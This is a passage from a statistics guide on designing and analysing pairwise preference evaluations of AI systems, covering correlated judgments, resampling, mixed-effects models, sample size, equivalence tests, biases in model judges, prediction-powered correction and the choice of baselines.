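Correlation between judgments can determine whether a published result is convincing. Tang and colleagues averaged the judgments of six raters and reported that a 61% win rate over Gemini 3 was significant (p < 0.05), but they didn't name the test. Six raters judging one pair for each of the 40 instructions would make 240 judgments. If these were all independent, the p-value would be below 0.001. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.4, they would carry as much information as 80 independent judgments, and the p-value would be almost exactly 0.05.

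### Resampling by prompt and by rater

Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance, and the design effect handles only one kind of grouping at a time. A simple alternative for grouping by prompt is to average the judgments on each prompt. With 60 prompts, this gives 60 numbers between 0 and 1, and the standard error of the win rate is their standard deviation divided by √60. This standard error already accounts for any agreement between raters of the same prompt.

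The bootstrap does the same job by repeatedly imitating the sampling of prompts. To resample by prompt:

1. Draw 60 prompts at random from the 60 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Take all the judgments on each prompt drawn, counting them twice if it came up twice, and calculate the win rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, sort the win rates, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% interval.

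Resampling must keep all the judgments on a prompt together, because drawing single judgments from the 180 would again treat them as independent. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) resamples whole dialogues in this way.

Resampling whole tasks can give almost the same interval as treating every judgment as independent. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, measures how often an automatic judge picks the same winner as people. They agreed on 72.4% of 2,990 decisive judgments. Resampling whole tasks 5,000 times gave an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%, while the formula for independent judgments gives 70.8% to 74.0%.

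Resampling by rater works the same way, with raters in place of prompts. To account for variation in both prompts and raters, researchers can draw each separately in every round and weight each judgment by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. If prompt 7 was drawn twice and rater 3 three times, rater 3's judgment on prompt 7 counts six times.

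Resampling by rater fails with very few raters. Three raters allow only ten different draws, and a sample of three is too small to show how much people in general differ. With so few raters, it is better to resample by prompt, publish each rater's win rate, and state that the interval applies only to those raters.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of grouping at once and copes with unbalanced designs, in which some raters did more work than others. For a study with two systems, its basic form is

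ln(P / (1 − P)) = overall preference + rater's lean + prompt's lean

where P is the chance that A wins a particular judgment. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero at 50% and about 0.41 at 60%. The model treats the raters' leans as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and the prompts' leans likewise. Software estimates the overall preference, its standard error and the width of each bell curve. In the notation of the statistical language R, the formula is *chosen ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt)*, where the lone 1 stands for the overall preference. This version needs decisive judgments, so researchers must drop the ties or use an ordinal model, which accepts ordered answers.

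*PLURAL* (2026) uses a statistical model of this kind, with an added term for country. The researchers trained a language model on survey data to reflect the values of a particular country. They then asked 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country. Each person compared responses to 10 prompts from a pool of 36. The trained model's estimated chance of winning against the original was 66%, with a z-score of 4.26 (the estimate divided by its standard error, on the log-odds scale). The z-score would have been about 10 if all 1,040 judgments had been independent, so by this rough calculation they gave less precision than 200 independent judgments would have.

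Allowing for grouping seems to have changed the conclusion of a second comparison, with a model trained on a different set of preferences. In that comparison, 72 people made 720 judgments, and the estimated win rate was 57%. If 720 independent judgments had produced the same rate, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.0002, but the mixed-effects model showed no significant overall preference.

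The 66% is the estimate for a typical rater and a typical prompt. Such an estimate is usually a little further from 50% than the raw share of judgments. The statistical model treats the prompts as a random sample, but the researchers chose the 36 on which automatic scores for the two models differed most, so the interval can't be applied to ordinary prompts.

Researchers can add terms for anything else that repeats across comparisons. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model to compare speech systems, with extra terms for the voice, the particular recording, each listener's opinion of each system and each listener's tendency to favour the first or second clip. Without the term for voice, a system could look better than it is because one of its voices happened to be pleasant.

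### Majority votes and individual judgments

When several people judge each pair, researchers can count every judgment or take the majority verdict for each prompt. Counting every judgment estimates how often a single rater prefers A. Majority voting estimates the share of prompts on which most of a panel prefers A, and that share can depend heavily on the size of the panel.

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing A on every prompt, deciding each prompt by majority vote raises A's win rate to about 65% with a panel of three, about 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101, even though no rater's preference is any stronger. If instead all raters prefer A on the same 60% of prompts and the baseline on the rest, A's win rate is 60% whatever the panel's size.

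A majority win rate on its own can't distinguish these cases. In Chen and colleagues' study, panels of three preferred generated interfaces to Claude 3.7's text answers in 84% of verdicts. Leaving ties aside, the interfaces could have reached that rate with as few as 56% of the individual votes, if they won every time by 2–1 and lost every time by 3–0, or as many as 89% if those margins were reversed.

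In practice, voting may make little difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses 150 pairs, each judged by the same three people, to compare a language model before and after further training.

| Rater | Wins for the trained model | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 57.0% |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 61.7% |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 49.3% |
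| Majority | 76 | 61 | 13 | 55.5% |

The three raters' judgments add up to 227 wins and 179 losses, a win rate of 55.9%, which is almost the same as the majority's 55.5%. But a sign test on the majority verdicts gives a p-value of about 0.23, while one that treats all 406 decisive judgments as independent gives about 0.02. The lower p-value is too low because the test counts each pair up to three times. Using majority verdicts avoids this but discards information, since a 2–1 verdict counts the same as a 3–0 one. An analysis that keeps every judgment and groups them by prompt avoids both problems. It still couldn't show what people in general prefer, because there were only three raters and one of them had no preference for the trained model.

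Voting also needs a rule for panels without a majority. The emotional-support study had five raters per dialogue and recorded a tie when no answer got three votes. Two votes for A, one for the baseline and two for "tie" therefore counted as a tie, although A had more votes than the baseline. The problem is worse with even-sized panels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons, each with two expert raters, who disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the tie-breaking rule determined the "majority" on about half the pairs.

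For most small studies, the win rate over individual judgments is the better main figure, with an interval that accounts for how the judgments are grouped. Majority verdicts are useful when the claim is about prompts, such as the share of prompts on which most people would prefer the new system. The level of agreement among raters, covered in a later section, helps readers interpret either figure.

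### Differences that the same win rate can hide

A win rate ignores how strong each preference is, so the system with the higher win rate can be the worse choice. In the example, raters might have found A slightly better in all 36 of its wins and much worse in all 14 of its losses. If only strong preferences counted, A would lose 14 to 0. A user who can tolerate a slightly duller answer but not a terrible one would then be better off with the baseline.

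Studies that record the strength of preference can check for this. When Feng and colleagues counted only strong preferences, all the win rates fell but the pattern stayed the same. Cohere found something similar. These results are reassuring about the systems tested, but a plain win rate could still make a system that is usually excellent and occasionally disastrous look much better than it is.

If model A has a 60% win rate over model B, it might have a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, or it might always win on a fifth of the prompts and have an even chance on the rest. In the second case, how much someone would gain by switching to A depends on how often they make the kinds of requests that A always wins.

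With one judgment per prompt, the two cases produce the same mix of wins and losses, so they can't be told apart from the total. Having several raters judge each prompt helps, because the second case produces more unanimous verdicts. But with 60 prompts and three raters each, the expected number of unanimous verdicts for A is 13 in the first case and 18 in the second, and chance could easily hide that difference. It is more informative to report separate win rates for types of prompt chosen in advance, such as Tang and colleagues' simple and hard instructions.

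## How many judgments are needed?

Researchers can estimate a win rate's uncertainty before collecting any judgments, because it depends mainly on how many they will collect. They can then plan for enough *statistical power*, the probability that a study gets a significant result in the test against 50% if a difference of a given size exists.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose raters prefer system A in a share ½ + δ of decisive judgments, where δ is the preference margin. With n independent judgments, the observed win rate varies around the true one with a standard error of about 1/(2√n). At the 5% level, a two-sided test finds a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true win rate lay exactly on that threshold, about half of all studies would miss the difference. For 90% of studies to detect it, the true win rate must lie another 1.28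 standard errors further out. The margin therefore has to be (1.96 + 1.28)/(2√n), which rearranges to

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / 4δ²

where α is the significance level, β is the accepted chance of missing a real difference, and each z is the point on the standard normal curve with the share in its subscript below it. For 5% significance and 90% power, this is 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Decisive judgments for 90% power | For 80% power |
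|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6,570 | 4,910 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 785 |
| 60% | 263 | 196 |
| 65% | 117 | 87 |
| 70% | 66 | 49 |
| 80% | 29 | 22 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. A study with 50 decisive judgments has 90% power only if the true win rate is about 73% or more, and one with 100 decisive judgments has that power only if the rate is about 66% or more.

The VIVALDI study had at most 60 judgments per comparison, so it could reliably detect only win rates of about 71% or higher. Two of its six versions won 56.7% and 60.0% of the time. Even if the true rate was 60%, a study of that size had only about a one in four chance of a significant result. Cohere's win rate against GPT-4o was 51.4%, based on 150 prompts. If that was the true rate, detecting it with 90% power would take about 13,400 decisive judgments.

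The table leaves out ties. About 21% of judgments between closely matched models are ties, so getting 1,050 decisive judgments would take about 1,330 in total. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same total, because it reduces both the margin and the spread of the scores. The table's figures also hold only if judgments are independent. With a design effect of 1.8, a 60% win rate requires about 470 judgments instead of 263.

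Researchers also have to decide which win rate to put into the formula. Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, A wins 28 of 50 pilot judgments (56%), so the full study needs about 731. But the 95% interval for that win rate is 42% to 69%, so the study might need only 75 judgments, or there might be no difference to find. Starting from the smallest difference that would matter is safer. If nobody would switch systems for a win rate below 60%, the study needs 263 decisive judgments whatever the pilot result. The pilot is still useful for estimating the tie rate and testing the instructions.

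### How often two systems are nearly tied

Whether these numbers matter in practice depends on how close real comparisons are. Lee measured this in four existing collections of human judgments, counting a comparison as nearly tied if the win rate was from 40% to 60%. The collections include MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions for chatbots; Pick-a-Pic, which contains choices between generated images; and BigCodeArena, where people can run two programs before choosing one.

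| Data | Comparisons | Share nearly tied |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models, at least 200 decisive judgments each | 18% |
| MT-Bench | 15 pairs of models | 20% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models, at least 10 each | 14% |
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models, at least 10 each | 41% |

Most of the comparisons needed few judgments. In the median Chatbot Arena pair, one model won 82% of the time, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Nearly tied pairs needed far more. Their median margin was 7.2 points in Chatbot Arena, which takes about 500 judgments to detect, and 3.7 points in MT-Bench, which takes nearly 1,900.

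These shares are rough. Six of the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs were nearly tied, so the share among similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%. The figures for images and code are even less certain because some of those comparisons had as few as ten judgments. With ten judgments, a model that truly wins 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of winning only four to six and looking nearly tied. The Chatbot Arena margins are more reliable, since the early margins closely matched the final ones for pairs with 50 early judgments and at least 200 in total.

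The leading models can be very hard to separate even on a large voting site. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the votes were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top-listed model.

Card, Henderson and colleagues warned in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that underpowered experiments were common in natural language processing research.

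### Can a better choice of prompts save judgments?

The information in one judgment grows roughly with the square of how far A's win rate is from 50%, so one judgment on a kind of prompt where A wins 70% of the time is about as informative as four where A wins 60%. Researchers could therefore collect a few judgments on every kind of prompt, then collect the rest where the systems seem to differ most.

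Lee proved that when the difference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no such plan does substantially better in the worst case than giving each kind its proportional share. Any kind that gets less than its share could be the one where the systems differ. Lee also simulated the two-stage plan by redrawing judgments from the existing data. The plan didn't help on Chatbot Arena, where the first stage mostly used up judgments. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, and most of the gain came from a few pairs.

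The proof is about whether two systems differ on any kind of prompt, not whether one wins overall. If A wins 70% of the time on code and loses 70% on poems, the systems differ, but A's win rate on an even mix of the two is 50%. A study that moved most of its judgments to code would have to reweight the results to match the original mix of prompts before reporting an overall win rate.

Another option is to use a curated set of prompts. Lee reports that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, and argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. The evidence for this is mixed. With equal numbers of judgments, the test statistics were higher on MT-Bench, but the median margin was slightly smaller (28.5 points against 32.1 on Chatbot Arena). The 1.5 figure is also doubtful, because nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt had only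 one judgment per pair of models, so differences between prompts can't be separated from differences between voters. Curated prompts can still reduce the number of judgments needed if they consistently bring out a difference, but the win rate then applies only to prompts of that kind.

Lee also found that allowing for correlation between judgments on the same prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors, but only one prompt in the Chatbot Arena data occurred twice for the same pair, so the adjustment could hardly have mattered. The finding can't be assumed to hold for a study with three raters on each of 60 prompts. If one rater supplies all the judgments, and the correlation between them is only 0.01, even an unlimited number give no more information than 100 independent judgments, which is too few to reliably detect a 55% win rate among people in general.

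### When a study finds no significant difference

If A wins 28 of 50 decisive judgments, the p-value is 0.48 and the interval for A's win rate is 42% to 69%. That interval includes a clear win for A, so the result doesn't show that the systems "perform comparably", as a paper might claim. Smaller studies miss differences more easily, which helps anyone who hopes to show that a cheap system is as good as an expensive one.

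An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. Researchers first state the largest difference they would ignore, such as five percentage points either side of 50%. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the true win rate is above 45% and the other that it is below 55%. Both must succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

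With 505 wins in 1,000 decisive judgments, the 90% interval is about 48% to 53%, so the systems pass. A study with 25 wins in 50 is a draw, but its interval of about 38% to 62% is too wide to pass.

If the systems are equal, a test with a five-point limit needs about 1,080 decisive judgments for 90% power, and one with a ten-point limit needs about 270. If the true win rate is 52%, the five-point test needs nearly 2,400, because the true rate is only three points from the limit. A company that only wants to show that a cheaper model is not much worse can drop the upper test. If the systems are equal, it then needs about 860 judgments to show that the cheaper model's win rate is above 45%.

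Researchers have to base the limit on what users would notice or care about, and set it before they see the votes. Otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to contain the interval.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

In a study with 50 decisive judgments, a system needs at least 33 wins, or 66%, for a significant result. If its true win rate is 60%, every significant result in its favour is therefore an overestimate. The table gives the exact chances for a study of this size.

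| True win rate | Chance of a significant win | Average win rate among those significant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8% | 68% |
| 60% | 24% | 69% |
| 70% | 78% | 72% |

Small studies reach significance mostly when chance has helped the better system. Among their significant results, a true margin of five points appears as 18 on average, and that average barely changes between true win rates of 55% and 60%. At 55%, about 3% of the significant results favour the worse system. Readers who see only significant results from small studies will therefore overestimate the difference between systems, even if every team reports its votes honestly. A larger repeat of such a study will usually find a smaller difference.

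Testing the votes repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result is significant makes false positives more likely. Suppose raters have no overall preference, and the researchers test the votes after each fifth of a large study, ready to stop at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, or to about 19% with ten equally spaced tests. The reported win rate also tends to be too high, because the researchers are more likely to stop when chance has raised it.

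The simplest remedy is to fix the number of judgments in advance. Researchers who want to be able to stop early can use a stricter threshold. If they check the results five times at equally spaced points, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Researchers can also use an "anytime-valid" interval, which takes more data but remains valid however often they check the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses one to estimate how often a model judge agrees with people on Chatbot Arena. Its method needed about 870 human judgments to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385, but only if the researchers fix the number beforehand.

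### Can model judges make up the shortfall?

A model judge can compare thousands of pairs in the time a person needs for a few dozen. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a model judge instead of a full human evaluation, which would have taken about 20,000 judgments, and checked some of the judge's results with a small group of people. The judge and the people favoured the same method in all six comparisons that both evaluated. This agreement supports the direction of the results but gives little evidence of the size of each difference.

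A more detailed check compares the judge with people pair by pair. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Navigator*, trained an AI agent to decide whether to keep, edit or replace a generated image, using a model that scores images. They then asked eight people to compare 40 pairs each, with the sides randomised and the scores hidden. Excluding ties, the model's scores matched people's choices on about 70.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers chose pairs with small, medium and large gaps between the model's scores, so the 70.3% depends partly on that mix.

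Larger comparisons give similar figures. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of 39,716 decisive human choices between chatbot answers. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), Chi, Hsu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites. It matched 65.6% of people's choices when it was given only the code, and 69.1% when it was also given a recording of an AI agent using each site.

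An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one system. Suppose people choose systems A and B equally often, and a judge matches 70% of their choices. If its errors are split evenly between the systems, it also prefers each one 50% of the time. If all its errors favour A, it prefers A 80% of the time. Collecting more verdicts from that judge would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50%.

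An LLM judge that agrees closely with people can still lead to false positives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with various biases and tested their scores for differences that didn't exist. On pass-or-fail scores, a judge whose agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) still produced false positives about 37% of the time. On five-point scores, the risk was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as "almost perfect".

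### Order, self-preference and other biases in model judges

Model judges also have order effects. The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench swapped the positions of two similar answers, and only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases. The direction of the effect varies between models. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose a score from a list of five and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. Without an order effect, each place would get 20% of the choices. On one set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time.

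This was a test of scoring, so the effect may be a different size for pairs. Chi, Hsu and colleagues used a simple remedy for pairs. They showed the model judge each pair twice, with the sides swapped, and averaged the results. Repeating a pair has little downside with a model judge, because its second answer isn't affected by fatigue or a wish to be consistent with the first.

Self-preference is harder to remove. The MT-Bench study had too little data to settle whether judges favour their own answers. Xu and colleagues cite later research in which models favoured text by themselves or closely related models, perhaps because they prefer wording that is predictable to them. Swapping the answers' positions or hiding the systems' names doesn't help, because the wording stays the same. If the obvious judge comes from the same company as one of the systems, using a judge from an unrelated company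 is a sensible precaution.

If judges share the same errors, a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

Researchers can also try to correct an LLM judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, but people may prefer long answers too. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries in a collection where human scores also rose with length. Measuring the judge's errors against human judgments is safer than assuming what they are.

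### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* makes this correction without requiring researchers to know the cause of the errors. They let the judge compare every pair and have people judge a random subset. In its simplest form, given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the other pairs − (judge's win rate − people's win rate on the subset)

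Suppose the judge chooses A in 62% of 1,000 pairs that no person has judged. On another 100 pairs, it chooses A 61 times and people choose A 53 times, so the judge overstates A's win rate by eight points. The corrected win rate is 62 − 8, or 54%.

The correction removes the bias on average but adds noise, because the eight-point estimate comes from only 100 pairs. If the judge and the people agree on 70 of those pairs, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 5.6 points. The win rate from the 100 human judgments alone has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the researchers would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

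A refined version avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it predicts people's choices poorly:

corrected win rate = people's win rate on the subset + λ · (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the subset)

The weight λ is estimated from the data and is about 0.37 here. The estimate is 53 + 0.37 × (62 − 61), or 53.4%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. This is about as precise as an estimate from 117 human judgments alone, though only 100 were collected.

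Arawjo gives a general formula for this gain:

effective human judgments = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where m is the number of pairs that people judged, N is the total number of pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. If both choose each system about equally often, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The table applies the formula to a study that would otherwise need 1,050 human judgments, with as many judge verdicts as the researchers like.

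| Judge's agreement with people | Value of each human judgment, at most | Human judgments still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 880 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 670 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 380 |

At the 65% to 70% agreement rates in the studies above, a judge therefore saves at most about a sixth of the human work. Arawjo's simulations showed worthwhile gains only when ρ² was about 0.4 or higher, which corresponds to agreement of roughly 82% or more, and almost no gains at 0.2.

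Newer automated judges may agree with people more often, but disagreement among people limits how high that agreement can go. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring A on every prompt, no judge can predict individual choices correctly more than 60% of the time. An automated judge will then barely reduce the number of human judgments needed for close comparisons, which require the most.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models. They kept a random tenth of the human votes (41 to 49 per pair) and replaced the rest with a model judge's verdicts. In some comparisons, the judge's uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The refined correction brought coverage close to 90%, but its intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. By a simple calculation, the human votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points,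 so the corrected verdicts did not make up for the shortage of human votes.

Sargent and colleagues report a much larger saving, up to 53% of evaluation costs, from combining a judge with human votes on a site that keeps choosing which models to compare next. That figure is from simulated data, and part of the saving comes from choosing cheaper comparisons. They also prove that a site with an imperfect judge must keep collecting human votes on randomly chosen pairs for its ranking to stay reliable.

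The correction works only if the human sample is drawn at random from the same pairs and researchers don't adjust the judge's instructions after looking at that sample, which would make the judge's errors seem smaller than they are. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human judgments for each condition. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses artificial data, scores from a judge that favored long answers showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly, even though the judge's agreement with people was high, at 0.83. Correcting the scores with a small human sample showed a gain of 1.4 points out of 25.

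*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proposes ranking a new model without any human judgments of its outputs. The method estimates a judge's biases from earlier models that both people and the judge have compared, then adjusts the judge's verdicts on the new one. It allows the new model's answers to differ from the old ones in measured features, such as length. But the adjustment will miss any bias that the earlier comparisons didn't reveal, and detecting such a bias requires new human judgments.

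## How are several systems and baselines compared?

A study of two systems produces one win rate. With more systems, researchers have to decide which pairs to show raters and how to turn the results into a ranking.

### Three designs and their costs

Researchers can compare every system with one baseline, compare every possible pair, or compare a sample of the pairs. The table shows the number of pairings, each of which needs its own judgments.

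| Design | 6 systems | 12 systems | Adding one system to 19 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the systems is the baseline | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Every pair | 15 | 66 | 19 |
| A sample of the pairs | 5 to 15 | 11 to 66 | 1 to 19 |

Large voting sites have to sample pairs of models. By September 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 1.37 million votes on 129 models, covering only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Chiang and colleagues concentrated the votes on closely matched models, where the result is most uncertain. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar way to add a model to a leaderboard. The new model is compared with opponents close to its current estimated strength, and each result narrows the range of that estimate. In a field of 20, it is compared with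 about 5 opponents instead of 19.

The sampled pairs have to link all the systems, directly or indirectly. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, their votes can't show whether A is better than C.

Comparing every pair requires more judgments only if each pairing gets a fixed number. Suppose researchers can collect 300 judgments for six systems of similar quality. If five of the systems are compared only with the sixth, the baseline, each pairing gets 60 judgments. If all 15 pairs are compared, each gets only 20, but the Bradley–Terry model can combine the direct and indirect evidence. A system's estimated win rate against the baseline therefore has a margin of error of about ±13 points in both designs. For two systems that are not the baseline, the margin is about ±13 points if every pair is compared and ±18 if systems are compared only with the baseline.

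The baseline design still makes sense when the only question is whether each system beats the baseline, because the answer doesn't depend on a statistical model. With three systems, there is little reason to add an outside baseline. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, point out that comparing all three with each other takes three pairings, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline.

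### Choosing a baseline

A win rate applies only to the two systems compared and the prompts used. *Avatar V* (2026), which presents a video avatar generator, reports that the generator won 85.7% of comparisons with OmniHuman 1.5 and 68.9% of those with Seedance 2.0. Either figure could appear in an announcement, and a reader's impression of Avatar V would depend on which one they saw.

A system's win rate can differ far more between baselines. In the archive footage study, Lu and colleagues included an older restoration method, RealBasicVSR, paired with a separate tool for the sound. This combination won 80.6% of the time against the unrestored footage and 12.5% against their own system, OmniVR. A new method that won 55% against OmniVR would be a much greater achievement than one that won 80% against the unrestored footage.

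The most useful baseline is usually what people would otherwise use. For a product, that may be the strongest current competitor at a similar price. For a new component, it is the same system without the component. An old or weak baseline can help show that a method has any effect, but it shouldn't be the only one. Researchers should report the baseline's exact version and the date, because a strong baseline can be outdated within a few months.

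Baselines also need as much tuning as the new system. If a team spends weeks adjusting the instructions for its own system but runs the baseline once with default settings, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning. The team can set the same limit on tuning time for every system, or use each developer's recommended settings.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people upload data and compare the reports that two AI models write about it. The researchers set three GPT-5.6 models to high reasoning effort and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to low, and Gemini came last of 12. The ranking is correct for the settings tested but may underrate what Gemini can do.

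A baseline that lacks an ability raises a similar problem. Lu and colleagues note that RealBasicVSR can't add colour, whereas OmniVR can. In the human study, they paired RealBasicVSR with a sound tool but no colouring tool, although they had tested two colouring tools separately. Some of OmniVR's lead may therefore come from colour. Pairing RealBasicVSR with both a sound tool and a colouring tool would have shown how much.

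A baseline of middling strength is best for ranking many systems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline, with AI models as judges, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on comparisons between every pair of models. With the mid-strength Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, about 98% of pairs of models came out in the same order as in the full ranking. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, the figure was 91%. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so the results on those requests couldn't help rank the other models. Human raters' judgments would have the same problem. "Middling" is relative to the systems in the study, so a ranking of leading models needs a strong baseline.

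### Comparing two systems through a third

Suppose A beats a baseline 70% of the time and B beats it 60% of the time. If A has strength a and the baseline has strength c, the Bradley–Terry model puts A's odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) at a / c, which is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. B's odds are b / c, or 1.5. Dividing one by the other removes the baseline:

odds of A against B = a / b = 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56

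chance that A beats B = 1.56 / (1 + 1.56) ≈ 61%

This assumes that each system has a single strength that determines its win rates against every opponent. The two comparisons must also use the same question and the same kinds of prompts and raters.

Lu and colleagues' raters compared every pair, so their results can be used to test indirect estimates. OmniVR beat the unrestored footage 95.8% of the time and RealBasicVSR beat it 80.6% of the time, which implies that OmniVR should beat RealBasicVSR 84.6% of the time. Using each of the three other methods as the common comparison instead gives predictions from 84% to 86%. OmniVR actually beat RealBasicVSR 87.5% of the time, so the indirect estimates were close but slightly low.

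The Bradley–Terry model's predictions may be less accurate for closely related systems. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes and reports that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the model predicts. It suggests that people comparing near-copies base their choice on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a company that wants to know how often people prefer its new version to the old one should compare the two directly.

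Indirect comparisons are also imprecise. If A wins 62 of 100 judgments against the baseline and B wins 55 of another 100, the difference is seven points. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both results:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +21 points, so B could easily be the better system. Published claims are often this weak. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which examines how large a benchmark needs to be when language models score it, collected 53 win-rate claims from papers. The median gain was 7.0 points, and 37 of the gains were too small to detect reliably with the number of test items used.

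Using the same prompts for both systems can narrow the interval, because A and B will both tend to win on prompts the baseline answers badly and lose on those it answers best. Suppose A beats the baseline and B loses to it on 20 of 100 shared prompts, while the reverse happens on 13. The difference is still seven points, but the interval shrinks to about −4 to +18. Sharing prompts doesn't narrow the interval if A's results are unrelated to B's, and it widens the interval if A tends to win where B loses.

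Comparing two systems of similar strength through a baseline takes about four times as many independent judgments in total as comparing them directly. Each system needs its own comparison with the baseline, and the errors of both comparisons add up.

### Average win rates

When raters compare every pair of systems, researchers often summarise each system by its average win rate over all its opponents. In the OmniVR study, the six methods averaged 91.0%, 56.5%, 47.7%, 44.1%, 39.6% and 21.1%. These averages must add up to 300%, because the two win rates in each of the 15 pairs add up to 100%, making 1,500% in total, and each method's share of that total is divided by its five opponents.

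A system's average therefore depends on which opponents are included. RealBasicVSR's average of 56.5% includes its 80.6% against unrestored footage. Without that opponent, its average falls to 50.5%, even though the raters' judgments are unchanged. A system's average can also fall because a rival has improved, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out about leaderboards that average win rates over several datasets.

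Adding an opponent can change which system ranks first. In the invented example below, A narrowly beats B, but B does better than A against C and worse against D.

| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 52% | 48% |
| C | 60% | 75% |
| D | 75% | 60% |
| Average | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Average after a near-copy of C joins | 61.8% | 64.5% |

If system A leads B and C on average win rate, adding a near-copy of C can put B ahead, because B's best result, which is against C, then counts twice. Ratings from a Bradley–Terry model have the same weakness, because they also depend on average performance. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ratings that near-copies can't shift. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research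 showing that a company could exploit average win rates by entering many slightly weaker versions of its own model.

For a small study, the simplest protection is to choose the opponents before collecting judgments and publish the full table of pairwise win rates, as Lu and colleagues did. Readers can then leave out an opponent they consider irrelevant.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

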